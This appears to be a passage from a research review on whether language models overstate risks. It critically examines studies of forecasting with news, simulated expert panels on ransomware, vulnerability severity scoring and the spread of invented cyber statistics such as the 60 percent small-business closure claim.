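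0.15 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.85 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.1084 + 0.0191 = 0.1275

Always answering 49 percent would add a penalty of (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.1156, bringing the score to 0.243. Qwen scored 0.250 with news. Nearly all of the difference between Qwen and the base-rate forecaster therefore comes from forecasts that were too high on average, and little comes from how Qwen's forecasts varied between questions.

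Lu and Zhang call this an "optimism bias", but the questions covered both good and bad events, such as a French football title and the collapse of a cryptocurrency company. The shift therefore looks more like response bias than optimism or alarm.

Reporting bias in the articles may explain Qwen's badly wrong forecasts. In those cases, genuine coverage had often suggested the wrong outcome, as with a reported apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. Lu and Zhang suspect that the model treats any article on the subject as strong evidence. Planted articles also changed forecasts, by almost the same amount whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

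The third version of Qwen in the table was told to stress base rates and discount speculation. It also read at most five articles instead of ten and applied a stricter test of relevance, so it is unclear which change helped. Schoenegger and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the instructions helped. When they told older models to start from the historical frequency of similar events, Brier scores improved by only 0.011, which could be chance. But those models had no articles to discount. Forecasting from one article at a time and taking the median also helped Lu and Zhang's original version of Qwen, lowering its score from 0.250 to 0.222.

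Larger models seem to handle news better. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions with and without news. With news, GPT-5 went from 63 to 66 percent correct, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each dropped by two to four points. Four points is only six questions, so none of these changes is strong evidence by itself.

The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of the geopolitics questions correctly without news. A correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the model's Brier score could not exceed 0.34, but the paper reports 0.40. The scoring may have treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

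Individual answers show how headlines can turn a model's correct forecast into a wrong one. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025, one model correctly answered no. After it was given headlines calling such a rise "likely", it changed its answer to yes. Asked whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,050, a model also switched from a correct no to yes after it was given optimistic headlines.

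Search does not generally harm forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that more advanced search is critical for forecasting a wide range of prediction-market questions, although it notes that earlier studies found search did not help or even reduced accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends limiting searches to vetted sources to keep out fabricated or poor material, though this makes the information less timely.

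### News or training text?

In Lu and Zhang's experiment, Qwen's average forecast was 18 points above the true rate without news, and another 16 points higher when it was given articles to read. The model and the questions were the same both times, so the articles caused the 16-point increase. Alarmist training text could explain only the first 18 points, and those could equally come from post-training or from a small model's tendency to give forecasts near 50 percent when it lacks the relevant information.

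Nemkova's main test also measures what the models had absorbed earlier, because it showed them no articles. Both influences affect the bots on the leaderboards and any chatbot with web search turned on. If such a chatbot gives the owner of the accounting firm a high figure, the owner could ask the same question several times with search on and several times with it off to get a rough idea of how much the pages it found contributed.

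## Cybersecurity risk estimates compared with experts and records

Researchers can score forecasts of wars and epidemics against public records, but cyberattacks on small firms often leave no public record, and nobody counts failed attempts. Researchers therefore mostly check a model's estimates of cyber risk against expert judgement or public databases of software flaws.

### How a cyber risk estimate is built

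The usual method multiplies a few factors:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

As an invented example, suppose the small accounting firm faces 20 serious attempts a year, each has a 1 percent chance of success, and a successful attack costs $50,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $10,000 a year. If a chatbot overstates every factor by 30 percent, the errors compound and the result is 26 × 0.013 × $65,000 = $21,970, more than twice as much. If it overstates the first two by 30 percent but understates the cost of a successful attack by 30 percent, the errors partly cancel and the result is $11,830.

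An attack's chance of success is also often calculated as a product, by multiplying the success rates of its steps. To hold a firm's files to ransom, an attacker has to get into the network, run malicious software, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and encrypt the files. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, started from success rates of 60, 50, 70, 65 and 80 percent for these steps, which multiply to about 11 percent. Small errors in a model's estimates for the steps can produce a large error in the total, because raising each rate by a tenth (66 percent instead of 60, and so on) raises the product to nearly 18 percent.

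### Nine experts and a simulated panel

Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI could add to the losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. For one kind, they collected estimates from human experts and a language model. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people uses ransomware to attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment.

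Nine security experts received baseline values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated each factor again, assuming the gang had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task. They revised their answers after a group discussion, following a version of the Delphi method, which gathers expert judgement in rounds. For the simulated panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and answered in a single round.

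The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Because of these gaps, the experts' estimates of the total added risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues warn that the model's totals may be too low, and note that the model resembled the more conservative human experts. Its written reasons focus on obstacles that AI can't remove, such as a gang's need for money and criminal contacts, and the limit on what a small firm can pay.

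If this is an error, it understates the risk. But the experts may have been wrong instead. Nine of the 43 people the team approached agreed to take part, and a few very high estimates raised the group's average for total risk.

The close match on probabilities is also less impressive because both panels started from the same baselines, and a probability that starts at 80 percent has little room to rise. A model that just repeated the baselines might have come close to the experts' estimates on the easier hacking tasks, which the experts thought would hardly help an attacker.

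The baselines came from news media, government agencies, law enforcement, consultants and companies that sell security products, and an expert reviewed them. Figures from such sources can differ widely. Murray and colleagues cite an average ransom payment of $330,000 for firms of this size, from the security vendor Sophos, and one of about $30,000 for attacks by partners of the LockBit gang in 2024, from the analytics company Chainalysis. The two figures cover different victims, so they don't contradict each other. But if a baseline is exaggerated, the exaggeration carries over into both panels' estimates, and comparing the panels can't reveal it.

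### The same scenario with other models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also worked on the earlier study. Each panel again had five simulated specialists, but this time another copy of the model acted as mediator. It summarised the estimates and arguments without naming anyone, and the specialists then revised their answers.

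Lorenz and Fritz first tried questions with known answers. They took three benchmarks of hacking skill, hid one AI system's score, and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Predicted and actual scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Always guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels' accuracy evidently depended on information about which AI systems are good at hacking, so it is weak evidence that they can estimate how often criminals succeed against real firms.

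They then compared the panels with two groups of human experts. In an earlier study led by Murray, these groups had estimated the chance that criminals with AI could develop working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points away from the more worried group, while Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away and gave higher estimates. A model's estimates can therefore be close to those of one expert group and still seem alarmist to another.

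On the ransomware scenario, the two models diverged sharply. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI that the panels considered, with the product of the first two rows added:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

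Multiplying medians gives only an approximate total, but Opus 4.1's is about 13 times the experts', while GPT-5.1's is 30 percent below theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also below the experts in the first study. If alarmist web text pushed all models strongly upwards, these three should err in the same direction, but they don't. A weaker effect could still be hidden by the differences between models.

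The two panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market equally often, so their written reasons seemed equally cautious. But GPT-5.1 concluded that the number of gangs could grow to about 2.7 times the baseline, and Opus 4.1 that it could grow to about 18 times.

A misreading explains one case in which the simulated specialists seemed optimistic. According to the worksheet, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the payment among victims who pay, but four of the five specialists in each simulated panel started from 30 percent of $550,000, or $165,000. Discussion made the error worse, because the one Opus specialist who had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 to be closer to the group. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all the estimates for the least capable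 AI were within 6 percent of $550,000.

This misreading lowers an estimate by 70 percent, which is also the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies prompted their models differently. Still, it would be worth checking whether Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake before treating its low figures as a sign of caution.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 survey of experts on melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates of the resulting sea-level rise were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120, even though climate change gets a great deal of frightening coverage.

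### What agreement with experts can't show

Agreement with security experts is weak evidence that a model's risk estimates are calibrated, because experts read the same vendor reports and news stories that end up in training data. If 10 percent of attacked firms close and the experts and the model both estimate 35 percent, they agree but are 25 points too high. Experts who investigate break-ins also mostly see firms where an attack succeeded, which could distort their sense of how often attacks fail. They do have first-hand knowledge that a model lacks, so a large disagreement with them is a reason to look closer.

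Insurance claims would be a more reliable comparison. An insurer knows how many firms it covers, how many made a claim in a year and how much it paid them, so a researcher could calculate a base rate and an average loss without relying on loss surveys, many of which are flawed. Claims data have gaps too, because insurers may turn away badly protected firms and small losses may fall below a policy's deductible. Neither panel study checked its estimates against claims.

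### Severity ratings

Software flaws have better public records. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a fixed formula that combines eight ratings. These include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much confidential data it exposes.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They compared the models' severity scores with the scores agreed between the software's makers and the people who reported the flaws. Across 30 combinations of model and prompt, the models scored between 45 and 91 percent of the reports too high and between 7 and 48 percent too low. Most combinations scored reports too high more often than too low, although at least one was close to balanced. When the prompt included an example, no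 model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as such.

The models often rated a possible consequence as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, possibly to plant a tool for remote control. The agreed rating recorded no exposure of confidential data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the exposure as high. When a report left out details, the models' ratings tended to reflect the worst case.

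The prompt, rather than the training text, may be the source of this apparent alarmism. Bounties usually increase with severity, so the people who write these reports have a reason to dwell on what a flaw could lead to. Feng and colleagues also point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, and that reports rarely rule out every such route, as a low score requires.

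Results on plainer text support the first explanation. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the short descriptions from a public database of more than 31,000 flaws. The models tended to give the most common rating. Some of these errors raised the severity, such as rating a flaw as open to attack over a network, while others lowered it, such as rating the damage as limited to one system. Both studies tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but Jafarikhah and colleagues asked for the eight ratings and not for an overall score, so the results are not directly comparable.

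Feng and colleagues mostly tested old models in *Narratives Mislead*, but they also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report did not mention, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate claims from observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. Two official labels for this flaw were 3.5 and 8.1, so it is impossible to say whether 6.1 was too high.

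A severity score may also not reflect the model's own assessment. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) found that one model's written score matched the score calculated from its own eight ratings in only 3.4 percent of cases. The researchers suggest that the arithmetic was too hard for the model.

Developers may prefer ratings that err high. *VLAI* (2025) describes a classifier that matched the eventual official severity about 85 percent of the time and often erred slightly high, which the paper calls "preferable in a security context". General-purpose assistants could also learn to err high in post-training.

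### Urgency and exploitation

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four older models how urgently an organisation should respond to 384 flaws. The answers ranged from "Track" (monitor the flaw) to "Act" (fix it immediately). Compared with answers derived from ratings by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, all four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training data skewed towards serious flaws may be one cause. This explanation is close to the idea that alarmist text raises the risk levels that models state.

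Random error is a simpler explanation for the result, because most of the flaws belonged in the lowest category, where the only possible mistake is to rate them too high. If 80 of 100 flaws belong there, choosing at random among the four categories would overrate about 60 of those 80. The study needed to compare the ratings with random or shuffled answers to show a real tendency to overrate flaws.

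Severity and urgency ratings are not probabilities. *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that CVSS scores describe a flaw's own properties, not its chance of exploitation in a given period. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used is a better record for checking probabilities. In the test data for *ThreatLens* (2026), a system for ranking flaws, only 2.5 percent of the samples later entered that catalogue. A model that gave those samples an average probability of 10 percent would overstate the risk fourfold.

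The catalogue omits attacks that nobody noticed. *Ties at the Top* adds that exploitation can begin before the listing date, so some apparent forecasts may concern attacks that had already started.

Researchers also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) distinguishes these forecasts from catalogue entries, which record outcomes. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that EPSS takes online mentions of a flaw into account. A language model influenced by heavy coverage could therefore agree with EPSS partly because both respond to the same publicity.

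*CyLens* (2025) tested whether models could predict future EPSS scores. One flaw's score jumped from 0.31 to 55.37 percent, and no model predicted this without information about recent events. The models underestimated the risk in this case, but one surprising case doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate risk on average.

Evidence is generally thinner on how well models predict exploitation than on how well they predict severity. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*. Reported accuracy was high for severity, but the results for exploitation came with more caveats. The models' advantage over older methods also varied with the period tested. To check whether models overstate the risk, a researcher could ask them for the chance that each of several thousand new flaws will enter the catalogue within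 a month, then compare the average answer with the share that actually enter it.

### Dramatic attackers and routine causes

Alarmist text might also affect which attackers a model describes. The owner of the accounting firm could be warned about foreign spies when a stolen password is the more likely problem.

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded hacking groups. The models had to extract facts such as the group's name and its method of attack. On full reports, which averaged about 3,000 words, roughly a quarter of the extracted items were wrong. The models also gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident, which is not the same as being alarmist. Because every report was about a sophisticated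 group, the test can't show whether models tend to name such groups rather than ordinary criminals.

None of the studies compared here measures that preference. The simulated specialists in the ransomware studies wrote about routine matters such as backups and network design, but the scenario had already identified the attacker.

Researchers could test this directly by asking many models, in varied wording, what is most likely to cause a data breach at a small accounting firm. They could count how often the models mention each cause first and compare the shares with insurance claims, or with the breach reports that some firms have to file. Murray and colleagues cite a Sophos survey that gives a rough idea of the answer for ransomware. Among firms with 100 to 250 employees, attackers got in with compromised credentials in 30 percent of incidents and through a software flaw in 29 percent. Sophos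 sells protection against both, so claims data would be a better standard.

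## Invented statistics and whether models repeat them

Where records of cyberattacks are missing, people often quote figures that nobody measured. These figures can help researchers work out what text a model learned from, because a distinctive one, such as the 60 percent closure rate, may be traceable to particular pages.

### Where the 60 percent figure came from

Nextgov's *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017) describes a search for the source of the claim that 60 percent of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. The earliest use Nextgov found was in a September 2011 Business Insider article by Ramon Ray, who worked for a small-business media company. Ray credited the article's opening statistic to the antivirus firm Symantec but gave no source for the 60 percent figure, which came at the end. Ray told Nextgov that the figure probably came from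 a security expert interviewed for the article, but could no longer remember the expert's name.

A month after the article appeared, the National Cybersecurity Alliance linked to it in a press release about a survey sponsored by the Alliance and Symantec. The figure later appeared in an Alliance infographic that credited Symantec. When Nextgov asked about it in 2017, Alliance staff thought it came from a 2012 Symantec study, but Ray's article was published before then. Symantec said it had not supplied the number.

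By then the figure had reached Congress. A Federal Trade Commissioner cited it in testimony, relying on a Denver Post article that credited the Alliance. An official from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also cited it in testimony, a senator put it in a letter to Amazon, and the sponsors of two bills included it as evidence. In a model's training data, these documents would appear as several respectable sources that agree, although they probably all depend on one unsourced sentence.

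The Alliance took the infographic down, and the bills' backers promised to remove the figure. A House committee staffer told Nextgov that the figure was not "hugely important" to the bill, though PYMNTS's *Analysts Challenge US House Data On SME Cybersecurity* reports that lawmakers cited it several times while debating the legislation. Some who used it knew its source was doubtful. MSP Success found a 2015 speech in which a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission acknowledged in a footnote that the testimony relied on for the figure gave no source.

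The figure was still on vendors' home pages in 2026. Security myths can last much longer than that. CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), a blog post from a Purdue University research centre, describes the advice to change passwords every month as an example. People had followed it for about 30 years when the blog criticised it in 2006, and NIST did not formally drop it until 2017.

The best evidence against the 60 percent figure is how few closures have been documented. According to MSP Success, the security researcher Adrian Sanabria has found 35 businesses over a 25-year period that appear to have closed mainly because of a cyber incident. If only 1,000 small firms a year had been attacked, a 60 percent closure rate would mean 15,000 closures in that time. Sanabria's list can't supply the true rate because it is incomplete, as small firms can close without anyone reporting why. But researchers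 seem unlikely to have missed nearly all of 15,000 cases.

The claim is also too vague to test. The security analyst Peter Singer told Nextgov that "suffering a cyberattack" could mean almost anything, including having a Twitter account hacked.

### National losses from a handful of answers

Other figures come from a real survey but depend on very few answers. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain how this happens. Researchers ask a sample of people how much they lost to cybercrime and then scale up the average:

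national loss = (total losses reported / people surveyed) × population

If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, and the population is 200 million, that answer alone adds ($50,000 / 1,000) × 200 million = $10 billion to the national estimate. A larger survey reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an example from *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, on Schneier on Security, one false claim of $25,000 among 5,000 people still adds $1 billion.

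False answers in a survey of losses don't cancel out, because a loss can't be less than zero. Someone who lost $100 can understate the loss by at most $100 but can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley describe a 2006 survey of identity theft in which the analysts discarded two answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

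For a similar reason, surveys can exaggerate how common a crime is. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 are victims, and 2 percent of the other 990 wrongly say they are. The survey then counts about 30 victims, three times the true number. If victims made the opposite mistake, they could lower the count by 10 at most. Surveying more people would not help, because the number of false claims would grow in proportion to the sample.

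Survey errors can also lower an estimate. When a few victims bear most of the losses, many samples will include none of them, and the resulting estimates will be too low. But the surveys people quote may not be typical, because security companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

A survey figure of this kind comes from an identifiable dataset, so it is not an invented statistic. But a chatbot could cite the correct source for the $10 billion figure and still leave the user with a badly wrong idea of the losses.

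### Ransomware and the 80 percent claim

People have used a more recent figure to make claims that its dataset does not support. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of 2,811 ransomware attacks to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

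The paper lists eight gangs, with 815, 548, 314, 189, 155, 93, 84 and 74 attacks. These add up to 2,272, exactly the number it attributes to AI-enabled groups. So once the team had labelled a gang as using AI, it counted all of that gang's attacks, whether or not anyone had seen AI in them. Removing the label from the largest gang, LockBit, would cut the share from 81 to 52 percent.

Little evidence supported some of the labels. For the gang Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the attacks in the dataset date from 2023 and 2024.

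The wording became stronger as the figure spread. The paper's main text refers to groups that use AI, but its summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and called the data comprehensive.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that security researchers then criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who monitors many of the gangs, said it offered no evidence that they used AI. MIT's business school took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the main point was that attackers' use of AI is growing and that someone should find a way to measure it. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the school promised a revised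 version. The criticism establishes that the paper had no basis for its 80 percent figure, but not that the gangs never used AI.

### Recalled, made up or supplied

A model that gives a false figure may have recalled it from its training text, made it up, or copied it from the prompt. Alarmist training text directly explains only the first case, so cleaning up that text would not stop a model from inventing figures or repeating false ones from a brochure that a user pastes into the chat.

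Models invent facts when they lack them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of a researcher's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) notes that a model can also cite the right dataset and still give the wrong number from it.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tried to trace such errors to training data. They gave 14 models from 2023 and 2024 a total of 10,923 prompts, checked the answers automatically, and searched large text collections for the facts that the models had got wrong. They sorted the errors into three types:

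| Type | What the training text contains | What it would mean for a wrong closure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | The model read a sound figure but gave another |
| B | The false fact, or a true one that the model took out of context | The model read "60 percent" and repeated it |
| C | Neither | The model made the number up |

An error can belong to both A and B, since a corpus may contain the truth alongside the falsehood.

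The pattern varied a great deal by subject. When models named software packages that don't exist, the names often appeared in the text collections (28 of 73 names for OLMo and 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B). When models gave the wrong college for an American senator, the right one was commonly in the text collections. When models described meetings between historical figures who lived at different times, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably made the meetings up.

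Finding a match in a corpus doesn't prove that the text caused the model's error. Only OLMo's developers had published their training data, so for the other models the team had to search corpora that those models may not have been trained on. Many of the matching package names were real. Some belonged to private files within a project or to programs in another language, and the models had used them in the wrong place. Numbers are also hard to trace because "60 percent" appears on countless pages about other subjects, so a search would need to look for the whole claim.

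In the same study, researchers asked models for academic references supporting false statements, such as the claim that chloroquine cures coronavirus. GPT-4 complied with 48 percent of these requests, and on average a third of its references were missing from the academic database Semantic Scholar. Llama 2 70B complied with 81 percent, and 77 percent of its references were missing. A user who asks a chatbot for the study behind the 60 percent figure could get a made-up reference too, though newer models may do better.

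### Tests with popular misconceptions

No published study appears to have tested how often models repeat debunked security figures when asked about them. MSP Success writes that AI tools spread the 60 percent figure but reports no test. TechRadar mentions that Google's AI search assistant dismissed the ransomware figure as "not supported by current data". That single answer came from a system that could read the criticism online, so it is weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

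In the nearest test, *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (March 2023), Chen, Arunasalam and Celik collected 122 misconceptions about security and privacy from earlier research. They presented each one to ChatGPT and Google's Bard with the words "I've heard of this claim" and asked whether it was true. On average, the chatbots supported 21.3 percent of the misconceptions. With repeated and reworded questions, the error rate rose to 32.6 percent, and the chatbots took at least two different positions on 44.7 percent of the reworded misconceptions.

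These results are not evidence that models exaggerate risk. Most of the examples printed in the paper understate a danger, such as the belief that any website with a secure connection is trustworthy, so a model that agreed with them would understate it too. The misconceptions were also beliefs rather than statistics, and both chatbots are long out of date.

Chen and colleagues then asked the chatbots for web addresses to back up their answers. In the sample, about 25 percent of the working links given in support of a misconception led to pages that debunked it, and about 10 percent led to pages with false information.

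### An autism study with a puzzling score

A newer study suggests that models do better on myths that many people have publicly refuted. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) on 28 statements about autism, 18 myths and ten facts. They report that the models were wrong 44.8 percent of the time and the people 36.2 percent. The models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism, but worse on myths about social and emotional life, such as that autistic people have no empathy.

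The overall scores are doubtful. The paper reports an average error rate of 36.2 percent, but its figures for how many people agreed with each statement give an average of about 24 percent. The researchers may have averaged agreement with all the statements, including the true ones. Across the 26 distinct statements (two appeared twice), that average is 37 percent, close to the reported score. Calculated this way, the error rate for someone who answered everything correctly would be 31 percent.

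If that is what happened, the models' higher score may mean only that they agreed with more statements. The comparison between myths could still hold, but the paper doesn't report the models' answers to individual statements or the exact model versions tested. Widely debunked myths may also be easier to reject for other reasons. "All autistic people are the same" is implausible on its face, and a model could reject it without any debunking in its training data.

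### Does debunking protect a model?

Training experiments allow a more direct test because researchers control the training text. Slocum and colleagues found that warning notices at the top of false documents did little to stop models from accepting plausible claims. Those notices labeled claims as false without giving the correct information. Tian and Rizoiu tested text that includes the correct information.

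The researchers first trained models on false capitals for some countries, then continued training without mentioning those countries again. The false answers persisted, and in one set of runs they increased from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on true statements about the same countries suppressed them, at least when the researchers asked for the capital directly. If statistics behave the same way, a model that has learned the 60 percent figure will not lose it just because later training text leaves it out.

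A correction can weaken a false claim without teaching the model the true figure. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on the corrected posts rarely made the false claim about arson arrests. But when the team asked at the end of training how many people police had charged, no model in any group gave the true figure of 24.

In a separate version of the experiment, specially written passages gave a count of either 24 or 183 and referred to either "charges" or "arrests". Models that read about "charges" described the 24 people accurately in at least half of their answers, while models that read about "arrests" never did, even when the count was correct. So an article that corrects a number but keeps a misleading description could leave the main error in place.

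The 60 percent figure is hard to correct because there is no good number to replace it. In its statement, the Alliance withdraws the figure and advises people to use better-sourced data, but gives no other closure rate. Next-word training on that page might teach a model that the claim is doubtful, but not what other number to predict after "the share of small businesses that close is". Many vendor pages complete that phrase with "60 percent".

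Pages that debunk a false figure also have to print it, and some do so prominently. Hive Systems says its page *60% of Small Businesses Close Within 6 Months of a Cyber Attack* will uncover the truth about misconceptions, but the title repeats the claim with no sign that it is doubtful.

Debunking therefore probably helps most when it states a clear alternative and appears often. The autism results fit that idea but are too uncertain to support it strongly. Nobody has tested the idea by varying the number of debunking pages given to a model.

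### When the bad figure is in the prompt

A chatbot may also read doubtful claims in a report that a user pastes in or in web search results, as models did in the forecasting experiments with planted articles. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied how six models judge such claims when sources disagree.

Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers varied only how that source presented its estimate. The source gave a bare number, described a sensible method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

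One impossible statistic was a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 percent, based on 2,400 customers. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times wider than reported. An interval as narrow as the one in the chat would take about eight million customers.

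Pradhan and Goley measured the lone source's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (lone source's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the lone source completely. In one case, the other sources estimated about 82 percent and the lone analyst estimated 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the analyst's confidence interval was suspiciously narrow, yet planned to answer between 52 and 55 percent, which is an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

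Bare claims had little influence. Adding a sensible description of the method gave them much more, and adding valid statistics as well increased it further. Using impossible statistics instead of valid ones produced an increase about 74 percent as large. When the researchers asked models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76 to 100 percent of the time.

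The models could often spot the problem when asked to review the claim on its own. All six identified the narrow interval in at least 95 percent of these reviews. An impossible correlation was harder to spot, and GPT-5.4 caught it only 20 percent of the time. No model caught an impossible p-value in more than 23 percent of reviews. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a user would learn little from the mere fact that a model objected.

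Pradhan and Goley then added warnings to the prompt. General advice to think critically had no meaningful effect. A second warning told the models to check whether the statistics were consistent, and a third listed the exact checks to make. The table gives the change in the source's influence:

| Model | Consistency warning: impossible figures | Consistency warning: valid figures | Exact checklist: impossible figures | Exact checklist: valid figures |
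|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

The researchers conclude that warnings produce general scepticism and not better judgement. This fits Sonnet and OLMo under the consistency warning, where trust in valid and impossible figures fell by similar amounts. It is too harsh on GPT-5.4 with the checklist and Opus with the consistency warning, which both lost far more trust in the impossible figures than in the valid ones. However, a user who could write the checklist would already know what was wrong with the figures.

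These results suggest that the ransomware paper would be more persuasive to a model than a bare claim, because it described a dataset of 2,811 attacks and gave a percentage to two decimal places. The 60 percent figure usually comes with no method, but it has the advantage that it appears on many pages. In the experiment, presentation mattered much less when most of the other sources supported the claim.

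Neither figure contains an arithmetical impossibility for a model to find. To reject them, it would need to know where they came from.

### How to test models on debunked security figures

An audit could begin by pairing about 30 debunked security figures with 30 well-documented ones of similar size and subject, so that a model can't score well just by rejecting every large number. The documented figures also need precise definitions, not vague terms like "suffer a cyberattack".

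Researchers would turn off web search and put each figure to the models in several ways. These are prompts for the 60 percent claim:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What share of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack? | Whether the model produces the figure by itself |
| What share close within six months of a dispute with their landlord? | Whether 60 percent is simply its usual guess |
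| Is it true that 60 percent close within six months of a cyberattack? | Whether it accepts the figure from a user |
| Summarise this brochure (which gives the figure as 45 percent). | Whether it accepts a number that few web pages contain |
| Write a briefing on cyber risks for small firms. | Whether the figure appears in ordinary writing |

The altered brochure helps to distinguish recall from acceptance. A model that repeats 45 percent without comment has taken the number from the prompt, while one that changes it to 60 is probably drawing on its training. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* cites a study in which a model sometimes made such a change, "correcting" an altered drug dosage it was given to another value.

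The briefing is needed because a direct question may miss the problem. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in seven of nine public briefings. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to word every prompt in several ways and repeat each wording several times. With six wordings and five repeats, 60 figures would give 1,800 answers per model. The 30 answers about each figure would not be independent tests, so the number of figures would still limit how far the results apply.

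Two people would then code each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They would code the figure as asserted if the answer presents it as fact, attributed if the answer presents it as someone else's claim, and corrected if the answer explains that it lacks support. Answers with a different number or no number need their own categories. "According to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, 60 percent close" would count as attributed, but coders should also mark the attribution as false.

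A useful summary is the difference

discernment = share of true figures asserted − share of false figures asserted

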